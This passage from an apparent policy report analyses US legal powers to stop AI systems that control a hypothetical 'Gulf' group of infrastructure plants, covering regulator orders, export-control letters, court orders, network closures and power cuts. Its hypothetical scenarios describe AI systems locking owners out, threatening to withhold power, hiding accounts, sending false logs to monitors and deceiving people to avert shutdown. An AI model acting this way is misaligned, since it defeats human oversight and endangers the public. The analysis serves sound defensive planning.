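The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases that involve AI and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecutors must notify it about such cases when it asks. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that they can skip the notice if there is an imminent threat to public safety. The notice requirement should therefore not delay an urgent request to a court.

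None of these documents creates a new power to command a private firm, and under *Youngstown* a president could not create one just by signing an order.

### What the preparedness work found missing

Egan and colleagues examined officials' plans for an AI emergency and found large gaps. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan improved information sharing, but did not explain how agencies would change policy quickly if the current rules proved inadequate. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan dated from 2016. The government had published a draft update in late 2024 but had not completed it by November 2025.

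They recommend a group under the White House's science office and the National Security Council to coordinate on AI and national security. The group would write playbooks that list the legal authorities available for each kind of risk and explain how to keep key decision-makers informed. They also propose regular exercises with companies, and would make Commerce's AI testing centre the lead agency for AI risks. The centre has useful expertise but no experience managing a regional blackout, so in the Gulf case it would probably be better as an adviser to whoever was responsible for the power supply.

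In October 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the testing centre's parent agency published joint voluntary practices for AI incidents, Hoefer reports. On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force discussed how to encourage infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share cyber-threat information was due to expire in December, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. If it lapsed, the Gulf group's suppliers might want legal advice before sending their records to CISA, and getting that advice could take much of the first day.

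### The first 24 hours in the Gulf case

Suppose that the owners in version B call the FBI and say that the AI systems have locked them out. A workable schedule might look like this:

| Hours after the call | Action |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The National Security Council brings the agencies together and names one official to lead. The FBI takes statements from the owners and collects their records. |
| 2–6 | The Energy Department and the grid operator work out how much of the 900 MW they could replace. Investigators find workers who can run the plants by hand. |
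| 6–12 | The governor decides whether to declare a disaster and whether to request Stafford Act aid. Hospitals and water utilities check their generators and chlorine stocks. |
| 12–18 | The Justice Department prepares a request for court orders. The homeland security secretary decides whether to declare a significant cyber incident. |
| 18–24 | Officials serve the orders, if the workers are in place. The president declares a national emergency only if a specific statute makes it useful. |

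The worst delay would probably come from the FBI and the Energy Department waiting for each other. The FBI would not want to disconnect the AI systems until Energy confirmed that the grid could survive the loss of the power plant. Energy could not confirm this until the FBI or CISA found out whether the plant would keep running without the AI. The official in charge should send engineers from both sides to the control room together, and plan to lose all 900 MW of the plant's output until they report back.

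CISA and the FBI could also delay the cyber declaration by waiting for each other. CISA might want the FBI to establish that the AI systems were acting without authority, while the FBI might want CISA's analysis of the computer logs before concluding that. In version B, the owners could end the delay by withdrawing the AI's authority in writing and inviting CISA in. In version C, there may be nobody to invite CISA, so the FBI would need to start applying for a search warrant in the first few hours.

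The governor and the White House might each expect the other to act. A governor may see a rogue AI as a national security problem, while federal officials may see a local power shortage and wait for the state to request aid. The governor's staff could draft that request in the first six hours, before anyone has settled what kind of emergency it is, and withdraw it if the state doesn't need help.

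In version A, officials should call the owner first, because one instruction from the owner to the AI systems might make an emergency declaration unnecessary.

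## Use each industry's regulator to inspect, restrict or halt operations

If the owner could not or would not give that instruction, officials would turn next to the agencies that already regulate the group's plants. Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, but no federal agency has a general power to give orders to the operators in all of them. Congress has granted that power one industry at a time, so an order that would be routine at the Gulf group's port terminal might be unlawful at its data centre.

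The table lists the main powers in simplified form. Most depend on a particular kind of danger, and none mentions AI.

| Power | Trigger | Order allowed | Duration | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) (Energy Department) | War, or an emergency such as a sudden shortage of electricity | Temporary connections, generation, delivery or transmission | 90 days, renewable, if it conflicts with environmental law; otherwise no fixed limit | Grid operators, utilities, plant owners |
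| Federal Power Act, section 215A (Energy Department) | A "grid security emergency" that the president identifies in writing | Emergency measures to protect or restore the grid | 15 days, renewable | Owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure |
| Transport security directive (Transportation Security Administration) | An urgent threat to transport security | Security measures | 90 days, or longer if an oversight board ratifies it | Pipeline and rail companies |
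| Port security rules (Coast Guard) | A breach of the rules, or a threat to the port | Conditions on operations, or suspension | Until the problem ends | Port facilities and ships |
| Clean Air Act, section 303 (Environmental Protection Agency, EPA) | Pollution that seriously endangers health or the environment | Whatever is necessary to protect them | 60 days, longer if the EPA sues | The polluter |
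| Clean Air Act, section 112(r)(9) (EPA) | An actual or threatened accidental release of a listed chemical | Whatever is necessary to protect health | No fixed limit | The plant's owner or operator |
| Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1431 (EPA) | Danger to a water supply that state and local authorities have not dealt with | Protection of users, including replacement water | No fixed limit | Water systems, and those who caused the danger |
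| Pipeline safety law (Transportation Department) | A hazardous pipeline | Restricted or suspended use | Until the operator corrects the hazard | Pipeline operators |
| Mine Act, section 107(a) (Labor Department) | Imminent danger | Withdrawal of people from the area | Until the danger ends | Mine operators |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 186 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | Extreme importance to national security or public safety | Federal entry and operation | No fixed limit | Licensed nuclear facilities |
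| Occupational Safety and Health Act, section 13 (Labor Department) | Imminent danger at work | A court order to remove the danger | 5 days if the court has not notified the employer | Employers |

### How the government has used section 202(c)

Section 202(c), which dates from 1935, lets the Energy Department issue orders without notice or a hearing. A company that obeys an order is not liable if doing so breaks an environmental rule. According to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, this protection applies even if a court later sets the order aside.

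By the same account, the department issued only 21 of these orders between 1977 and 2024. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) counts 43 orders and extensions between May 2025 and 2 April 2026. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists another 30 numbered orders by 13 November, for a total of at least 73 in 18 months. Other counts are lower, but all show a steep rise. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) counts events instead of orders. It lists 39 between 2000 and 1 October 2026, 23 of which began in 2025 or 2026.

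Some of the recent orders let grid operators run power plants beyond their pollution limits for a few days during a heatwave or storm. Others kept ageing plants open past their planned retirement dates. In April 2026 these covered six plants with about 4.4 GW of capacity, nearly five times that of the Gulf power plant.

The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan became the test case. In May 2025, a week before the plant was due to close, the department ordered it to stay available. Its owner put the net cost of compliance at $259 million by 30 June 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the first order. The court defined an emergency as "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular". The department must also find that the responsible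 state will not act in time. The danger itself can be years away. For example, a nuclear plant likely to fail in three years could qualify if it needed urgent work now and the state would not require it.

The ruling may not be final, because the department has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A group of states led by West Virginia supports the request, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports. The department had argued that the statute gives it broad discretion to decide what an emergency is and how to respond, according to Mondaq's *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court*. In November it issued a seventh order for Campbell, which CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* describes as defiance of the court. Officials in the Gulf case should still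 assume that the ruling stands.

### Whether section 202(c) could stop a power plant

Congress wrote section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to keep power flowing, and it would be difficult to use it to shut a plant down. The orders it lists all concern supply. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026) cites the Department of Energy's regulations, which define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". Closing a plant that provides 40% of a region's electricity would cause such an emergency.

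However, the section arguably lets the department order a particular plant to generate less, because it allows the department to order "such generation" as will best meet the emergency. The Congressional Research Service reads the section as covering almost any temporary change to the electricity system, but notes that the department does not appear to have used it to make a generator cut its output or stop.

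The closest precedent dates from a winter storm in January 2026 when, according to Bisnow, the department let two large grid operators direct data centres to run on their own generators and stop drawing power from the grid. The purpose was still to prevent blackouts, and the data centres could keep working. A similar order could put the Gulf data centre on its 72 hours of fuel, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no US official could lawfully cut power to an AI system's computers quickly.

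An order to stop the Gulf power plant would be easiest to defend if the plant itself endangered the grid. If its output swung so sharply that neighbouring plants began to disconnect, removing its 900 MW might save the rest of the system. Even then, the department would have to explain why nobody else could act, because the grid operator can already tell a generator to reduce output or disconnect for reliability reasons. The appeals court also stressed that states decide which power plants open and close, so a long-term closure would be a matter for the state. In Texas, for example, the utility commission can suspend a generating company's registration for significant violations, but losing control of an AI system is not in itself a violation.

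Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is worded more broadly. The department can order any emergency measure needed to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. Such measures could include disconnecting a plant. But the president must first identify a grid security emergency, meaning a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack that threatens the grid. No president is known to have done so. For a cyberattack, the statute requires a "malicious act using electronic communication", and the Gulf group has not attacked anyone.

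That could change quickly if the AI systems threatened to cut off 900 MW unless officials withdrew an order. They could also use the data centre to disrupt the grid. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that attackers could make one facility's demand jump or fall by more than 100 MW by rescheduling its computing work. The Gulf data centre draws 150 MW, about 7% of the region's demand. The government would still have to persuade a court that an act can be malicious when no human intended it. That argument would be easier to make in version B if the owners had already ordered the AI systems to stop.

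### Agencies that can act at once and agencies that need a court

The Coast Guard has the most direct power over any of the group's plants. Its port security regulations require each covered terminal to have an approved security plan, and they let the local commander, the Captain of the Port, restrict or suspend operations at a terminal that breaks the rules. The commander can also control ship movements. A 2024 executive order extended the Coast Guard's port powers to cyber threats, so officials can act before a crane or valve fails.

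The EPA can also stop a plant. Under section 303, it must go to court if a lawsuit would protect the public quickly enough. Otherwise it can issue the order itself after consulting state and local authorities and trying to confirm its information. In May 2021 it ordered the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands to pause all operations for up to 60 days, after repeated accidents had sprayed oil on nearby homes. That order is a useful precedent for the chlorine plant because it halted a whole industrial site, but the EPA had evidence of actual harm at the refinery. Section 112(r)(9) might suit the chlorine plant better, since it covers a threatened accident and chlorine is on its list.

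Pipeline regulators can suspend the use of a hazardous pipeline, and can skip the usual prior hearing if delay would probably cause serious harm. The Transportation Security Administration's cybersecurity directives are less suited to halting operations, because they mostly require companies to report incidents, protect their networks and prepare for failures. The agency began issuing them to pipeline companies after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers in 2021, and later added railways. In the Gulf case, the agency could direct the power plant's gas supplier to cut its computer links with the group while continuing to deliver gas.

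The Labor Department's mine inspectors have much stronger powers than its workplace inspectors. A mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to withdraw people from the area, and does not need a judge's approval. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) who finds the same danger in a chlorine plant can warn the workers and ask the employer to stop. If the employer refuses, the department has to ask a federal court for an order. The slower OSHA procedure applies to the Gulf group because it has no mine.

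Inspectors may need a warrant to enter a site. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that OSHA needs one if an employer refuses entry. To get it, the agency doesn't have to show evidence of a crime, and a specific complaint from a worker can be enough. The AI systems could delay an inspection by keeping the gate locked, but a manager with authority over the site might be able to consent to entry. Officials should have the warrant application ready in case nobody consents.

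Nuclear law provides the strongest model. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds a case extremely important to national security or public health and safety, section 186 lets it enter and operate a licensed facility before holding any hearing. This is a step-in power, which lets a government temporarily direct or operate a private facility. Section 188 also lets the commission take possession of a plant whose licence it has revoked if the public needs the plant to keep running. The government must pay the owner for its use. Neither section 186 nor section 188 requires a declaration by Congress, unlike the separate wartime power in section 108.

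The nuclear provisions deal with the main difficulty in the Gulf case, which is that the region needs the plant even if its operator is unacceptable. In using them, the commission can also draw on the detailed knowledge of each site and its staff that it gains through licensing. Gas plants and chemical works have no equivalent. The EPA can use its emergency powers to order a chlorine plant to stop, but not to install a new operator and run the plant as a business.

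### Gaps in chemical security and incident reporting

Until July 2023 the Homeland Security Department could have given the chlorine plant a much more useful order, to reduce or stop operations. It could issue that order without a hearing if a violation or the risk of a terrorist incident created an imminent threat to life, and the plant would have followed safe shutdown procedures. The power came from the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. Chlorine was on the list of chemicals that could bring a site into the programme. Plants had to protect their chemicals and control systems, and the government checked workers against its terrorist watchlist.

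Congress let the programme expire on 28 July 2023, and CISA lost its power to inspect these sites or demand security plans. It still offers voluntary advice. The EPA and OSHA regulate chemical accidents, but they are poorly placed to deal with someone who deliberately takes over a plant's control system. The Coast Guard, which enforces port security law, may partly fill the gap. The programme exempted plants covered by that law, and the chlorine plant might be one of them if it has its own dock. Officials should check whether the port terminal's security plan covers the plant.

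Incident reporting requirements are also incomplete. Once a final rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require many companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later postponed its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026, so lawyers would have to check whether the rule was in force when an incident occurred.

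Even with the rule in force, the first report would probably not come from the Gulf group, because the company that suffers an incident has to report it and AI systems handle this company's paperwork. In version A there would be no incident to report. In version B the owners could report a loss of control themselves. In version C officials would depend on outsiders, such as a gas supplier or the grid operator, who might notice strange instructions well before anyone inside the group told the government.

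### Whether AI should be a critical infrastructure sector

The American Security Project proposes making AI data centres the 17th critical infrastructure sector, under CISA. Data centres currently fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, and no agency is responsible for leading the national response to an attack on them. No federal rule generally requires background checks for people with access to them. The proposal would add minimum standards for physical and cyber security.

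The proposal would make it easier to find the responsible officials, and a standard on physical access could help investigators learn who can enter the Gulf data centre. But listing a sector would not let CISA give orders to a private data centre. The proposal also calls for "continuity of compute", which means keeping AI data centres working through attacks and power failures. Extra backup power and spare sites make sense for a hospital's data centre, but in the Gulf case they would make the AI systems harder to stop.

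The debate also tends to combine two problems: data centres that may be critical because hospitals or banks rely on them, and AI systems that may be dangerous because they control sites such as chlorine plants. The second problem calls for rules on who can override the system, wherever its computers are.

### Orders for each Gulf plant on the first day

At the power plant, officials would first want to keep electricity flowing. The grid operator could instruct the plant to hold its output steady, while the Energy Department prepared a section 202(c) order in case the AI systems threatened to withhold power. The department can act on such orders quickly. In January 2026 it approved a request from the main Texas grid operator the same day (ERCOT, 2026).

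The appeals court faulted the Campbell order for giving "no specifics about its potential severity, timing, location, or likelihood". A Gulf order should therefore state how much power the region would lose, when and where the shortage would occur, and why the state could not prevent it. The potential loss of 900 MW would be easy to document, but showing that the loss was likely would require evidence from the plant's recent operating record, such as ignored instructions from the grid operator. The Energy Department and the EPA should also agree on the plan beforehand, because a section 202(c) order overrides conflicting environmental limits.

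Inspectors would visit the chlorine plant before any order to stop it. They would check the storage tanks, the leak detectors and whether workers could shut the process down by hand. If they found a serious risk of a release, the EPA could order the company to reduce the chlorine on site and shut down in stages under human control. Water utilities would need time to find another supplier. An order based only on the plant being run by an AI system would probably fail in court. A worker's statement that the system had ignored a manual command during a pressure alarm would be much better evidence.

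The Coast Guard could act at the port terminal within hours. It could inspect the terminal, interview its security officer and compare actual practice with the approved security plan. If the AI systems decided who entered the site and the security officer could not overrule them, the terminal would probably be in breach. The Captain of the Port could then suspend cargo handling or keep ships away. Before that happens, officials should find out whether the power plant or the water utilities depend on anything that comes through the terminal.

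The data centre, where the AI systems run, has no equivalent regulator. State environmental officials may regulate its generators, and local fire officials can usually clear an unsafe building, but those powers depend on hazards such as smoke, fuel leaks or faulty wiring. Using a minor fire violation as an excuse to shut down the AI systems would invite a legal challenge, and officials would still not know how the other three plants would behave without them.

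Regulators would send the same kinds of order in all three versions, but to different people. In version A, the orders would go to the owner. In version B, they would go to the owners and to the people named in each permit or security plan, who may be able to act even if the owners cannot. In version C, regulators would rely almost entirely on those named people. If they resigned or the AI systems ignored them, the regulator would have to go to court, because none of these regulators could appoint new managers.

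### What happens if the AI keeps every rule

An AI system might comply with industrial rules better than human managers, since it can check every instrument and file every report on time. The Coast Guard would then have no breach to punish, and a state would have no violation to justify suspending the company's registration. A complete record of compliance would also help the group challenge any order in court.

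The EPA's emergency powers depend on danger, so it could use them even if the group had complied with every rule. Officials could argue that a chlorine plant is dangerous if people cannot take control of it from the AI, even when it runs perfectly. The argument has some force, because a rare failure could kill many people, but a judge would probably want evidence that such a failure was likely enough to justify stopping the plant. A drill in which the workers could not regain control would support the officials' case.

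The drill might also reveal a violation. OSHA and EPA rules require plants with large amounts of chlorine to have written procedures that assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators. If the AI systems could override those operators, the plant would have the required procedures without following them. Inspectors should therefore ask for a demonstration instead of relying on the group's records.

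Besides human oversight, the EU's AI Act requires some high-risk AI systems to have built-in limits that they cannot override, as Sharma and Pursiainen explain. US regulators have no general rule of this kind. They could write one for their own industries, but ordinary rulemaking often takes more than a year. Security directives for pipelines, railways and ports are faster, but they would not cover the power plant or the data centre. If the group in version C passed every inspection and drill, these agencies would have no lawful reason to stop its plants, even if they were certain that no human directed it.

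## Switch off the AI: orders to developers, data centres, networks and utilities

If inspectors found nothing to punish, or if the plants ignored their orders, officials might try to stop the AI systems themselves. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, says in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping them could be "trivially easy" in a single building, where it might mean cutting the power or blocking internet access. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that very capable systems are harder to stop because they run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull".

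The Gulf group's AI systems run in one known data centre, and a technician could probably disconnect the centre in minutes. Officials would first have to find someone able and willing to do it, give that person a lawful order, and make sure the power and chlorine plants could run without the AI.

### Six ways to stop an AI system

Colgan and colleagues, mainly at Brown University, arrange the options in six escalating steps, from monitoring to disconnection from the electricity grid. For each step, the table gives their account of who would act and what could go wrong, and adds the main legal authority.

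| Step | Who acts | Legal authority | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Its developer, or the company using it | Contracts; subpoenas and warrants for records | The system may hide its activity, or nobody may be watching closely |
| 2. Cancel passwords and network access | Developer or cloud provider | Terms of service; a court order if the provider refuses | The system may hold accounts that no human knows about |
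| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Terms of service; a court order; sometimes export controls | Copies may run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Its operator | A court order or a search warrant | The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and courts take time |
| 5. Cut every network connection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | A court order; section 706 of the Communications Act in some emergencies | One missed connection may be enough |
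| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility or grid operator | No clear authority for this purpose | Backup generators, or computers abroad |

The first two steps are normally voluntary, and both already show signs of weakness. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents in tests have used accounts their operators did not know about, and may be able to get around monitoring. OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios reports that the company now uses AI to watch its agents, and that its stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such a system might have helped in July, when staff misread the warnings, but it would protect the Gulf region only if the group had installed one and left it on.

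Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to cut the power when the danger is moderate and comes from a moderately capable system on machines they can identify. In a much worse emergency, governments might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Their example of moderate danger is a hacking agent that a mid-sized firm builds on a licensed model and runs on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong, and the model's developer has no control over the modified agent.

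The milder steps could fail because the developer refuses to act, because it cannot, because the AI has turned the company's own passwords and monitoring against it, or because people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. Officials should consider that these failures may be related, since Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

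### The order against Anthropic's models

The best evidence about the third step comes from an order the Commerce Department sent Anthropic on 12 June 2026 about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most powerful models. The order was an is-informed letter, a private notice that a named export now needs a licence. It covered access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

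A report from Amazon the day before apparently prompted these events. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and the company's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the flaw could have helped someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model.

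Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a very different account. It says that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and that the demonstration Anthropic reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe models in principle, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

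Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and not on a phone call. He also said other departments did not have to review it, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval. Commerce can therefore issue the letters quickly, but loses a chance to catch mistakes.

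Commerce partially reversed the restriction after negotiations. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

### Whether the order was lawful

Commerce had used is-informed letters before, mostly to control sales of semiconductors. One in August 2022 required the chip designer Nvidia, effective immediately, to obtain a licence before exporting certain chips to China and Russia, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because the order covered foreign nationals everywhere rather than particular buyers.

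Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the legal authority plausible. He considers the model's weights, its answers and access to it separately. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. The model's answers might also count as technology, since the export rules define the term to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as hacking tools.

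Remote access is the hardest to bring under export controls, because they have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to such use. Rozenshtein argues that without that law, Commerce would have to justify a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards could do so.

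Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Under the export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But a customer who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the form of a program that computers run, to the source code that programmers wrote. The rules nevertheless exclude object code from this kind of export. It is hard to see why a difficult and uncertain reconstruction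 should count for an AI model if it does not count for ordinary software.

The letter was also weak because it cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied to every foreign national and did not identify a military use. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, relying partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay reach different conclusions, but he also thinks it far from clear that remote use is an export. The legal authority was probably weakest over remote use, which mattered most to customers.

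### Why the order worked, and whether it would work on the Gulf group

The order took effect despite these doubts because the people who controlled Anthropic's servers chose to comply, even though they disputed the facts. They also had a personal reason to comply, since a wilful breach of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

Suppose that the software in the Gulf data centre sends queries to a model on a developer's servers. If the developer received a similar letter, it could keep serving the group without a licence in versions A and B, because a company incorporated in the United States is not a foreign person under the export rules. It could also keep serving the American subsidiaries in version C, even though their parent is foreign. The letter would stop the group only if the developer withdrew the model from all its customers, as Anthropic did, and some of those customers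 might be hospitals.

Officials might do better to phone the developer, which could close the group's account under its terms of service. This requires no statute and doesn't affect other customers. But the group might have a replacement model ready. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor quoted by USA Today, explains that an AI agent consists of a model and a small program around it, and that the program can switch to another company's model. Officials should therefore use the group's payment records to identify all its AI suppliers, then call them all at the same time.

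### Court orders against computers

Colgan and colleagues expect going to court to be the realistic option if private firms do not act voluntarily. A court order can cover the generators and network links as well as the power supply, whereas a utility can disconnect only its own lines.

The government would still need a legal claim, which it could base on any law the group had broken or on a danger to health that a regulator had found. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court let the federal government obtain an injunction against railway strikers who were obstructing the mail and interstate commerce, without relying on a specific statute. Lawyers could cite *Debs* if the AI systems blocked the port, but they should not depend on it, because a modern court might read such an old decision narrowly.

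A search warrant could be faster than an injunction, since a judge can approve one by telephone. Investigators would have to show probable cause that the servers held evidence of a crime or that someone had used them to commit one. In 2009 FBI agents with a warrant took servers from a data centre in Dallas, which cut off dozens of businesses that used the site. One of them asked a federal court to order its equipment returned, and the judge refused. A warrant for the Gulf servers would in practice act as a shutdown order, though its legal purpose would be to preserve evidence.

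Courts can also order outsiders to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a phone company to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The help must be necessary and not unreasonably burdensome. The firm that maintains the Gulf data centre's generators would be an obvious candidate, since its engineers know how to turn them off.

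The US government has used court orders to disable software when it could not find the people behind it. Most of these cases involve botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In April 2011 the Justice Department sued 13 unnamed defendants over Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords. With the court's permission, officials took over five control servers and 29 internet domain names. They then used a replacement server to send infected computers in the United States a command to stop running the program. Signals from those computers fell from nearly 800,000 to fewer than 100,000 in about ten days. Since 2016, a single judge has been able to authorise remote searches of infected computers in many districts at once.

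Coreflood is a helpful precedent for version C because no human defendant had to appear. But Coreflood ran on other people's computers without their permission, while the Gulf systems run on the group's own. It would be a closer precedent if the AI systems had broken into outside networks, or if the owners in version B had formally withdrawn the systems' authority. Takedowns also do not always last. Police in several countries disabled the Emotet botnet in January 2021, but it was active again by November.

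### Closing networks under section 706

A president might use section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 to avoid waiting for a court. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes it as a power to take control of "wire or radio communication facilities" in wartime or a national emergency, but the U.S. Code sets different conditions for wire and radio. The president can close radio stations, or let a government department use them, after proclaiming almost any national emergency, but must proclaim a state or threat of war before closing or taking over wire facilities.

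The difference goes back to the Second World War. In June 1941 the Justice Department (1941) advised that an emergency proclamation would let the president close "any and all radio stations" or put them under government control. Congress added the power over wire systems in January 1942. A congressional report on the bill noted that the president had held power over both radio and wire systems in the First World War, but that this power had lapsed.

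In the Gulf case, a national emergency would probably let the president close the group's satellite terminals and microwave links. Its fibre-optic cables, which would carry far more of its traffic, would count as wire, and the president would have to proclaim a threat of war to close them. It is difficult to argue that a company that has attacked nobody poses such a threat, even if it has a foreign parent. The penalties would not deter the group either, because the maximum fine for a company that disobeys is $5,000 unless it intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

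Some lawyers have considered using the radio rule against computers. Besides radio stations, it covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the wording could arguably cover most servers and data centres but doubts courts would accept this. Those doubts seem justified, because a server emits some radiation but can't be used for navigation. The institute also states that no president has ever used the rule. That claim is more doubtful for radio than for computers, because the Code's notes list a December 1941 order on the use and control of radio stations.

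If a president invoked section 706, the director of the White House science office could exercise most of the section's powers under an existing delegation. The office does not operate networks, so it would have to send orders to each carrier. It would first need a complete list of the data centre's connections, and the group might be the only one with that list.

### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues give several reasons why officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. Officials might not know where the AI was running, because a system needs far less computing power to run than to train and so can use smaller, less visible sites. Backup power might keep the site running, as it did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. It is also unclear who could give the order. Sections 202(c) and 215A of the Federal Power Act, for example, concern the supply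 and security of electricity, not the conduct of a customer. If a system could move to other computers faster than officials could find it, a power cut would probably fail whatever the law allowed.

Texas has the most relevant state law. Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, covers sites on the main Texas grid that draw at least 75 MW, half of what the Gulf data centre draws. Most large sites that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator orders rolling blackouts. The law also provides for the operator to make large users reduce demand or switch to backup generators in a grid emergency.

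This would provide the equipment to disconnect the data centre, but not the legal authority. If the Gulf data centre was in Texas and connected after 2025, it would probably have a remote switch, but the law allows its use only during an electricity shortage. An official who declared a false shortage to stop an AI system would be misusing the law.

Other grids are adopting similar rules. PJM, which runs the grid from Virginia to Illinois, says it will cut supply to data centres of 50 MW or more during shortages from June 2027, according to ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*. Operators will usually get payment and between 30 minutes and a few days of warning. Many will switch to diesel generators, which eases the shortage but would defeat an attempt to shut down a computer by cutting its power.

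The Gulf data centre might not depend on a utility, because it needs only a sixth of the output of the group's own power plant. If a private line connected the two and a utility disconnected both from the grid, the region would lose the plant's electricity but the computers would keep running.

The estimate of 72 hours of fuel may be too low, because it assumes the data centre uses its full 150 MW. If the AI systems that direct the group needed only a tenth of the machines, and the rest were switched off along with most of the generators, the same fuel might last almost a month. Officials would have to ask fuel suppliers to stop deliveries and then wait for the fuel to run out.

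### The Gulf case against the clock

The table compares the two routes, starting when officials decide that the AI systems must stop. The times are estimates that assume a judge is available, the utility agrees to act and the group has no private power line.

| Hours | Through a court | Through the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Investigators find the machines and the people who can switch them off. Engineers prepare to run the plants by hand. | Officials find out which lines supply the data centre and look for a statute that allows a cut. |
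| 12–18 | Prosecutors draft an application with sworn evidence. | The utility's lawyers examine the request. |
| 18–21 | A judge hears the application without notice to the group. | The utility cuts the supply. The generators start, with 72 hours of fuel. |
| 21–24 | US marshals serve the order on the data centre's managers and contractors. | The AI systems keep running. |
| 24–36 | Staff take manual control of the plants and then shut down the AI. | The AI systems keep running. |
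| 90–93 | | The fuel runs out, if the data centre has used full power. |

The court route is much faster than cutting the power if somebody obeys the order. If a utility cut the supply in the first hour, the generators in the table would keep the computers running until about hour 73. Arguments over evidence could delay the court route by two days, and it could still finish before the generators ran out of fuel.

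Under Rule 65, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. The government's lawyer must explain in writing why the group should not receive notice. Here, the reason would be that the AI systems could use the time to lock out the workers or move elsewhere.

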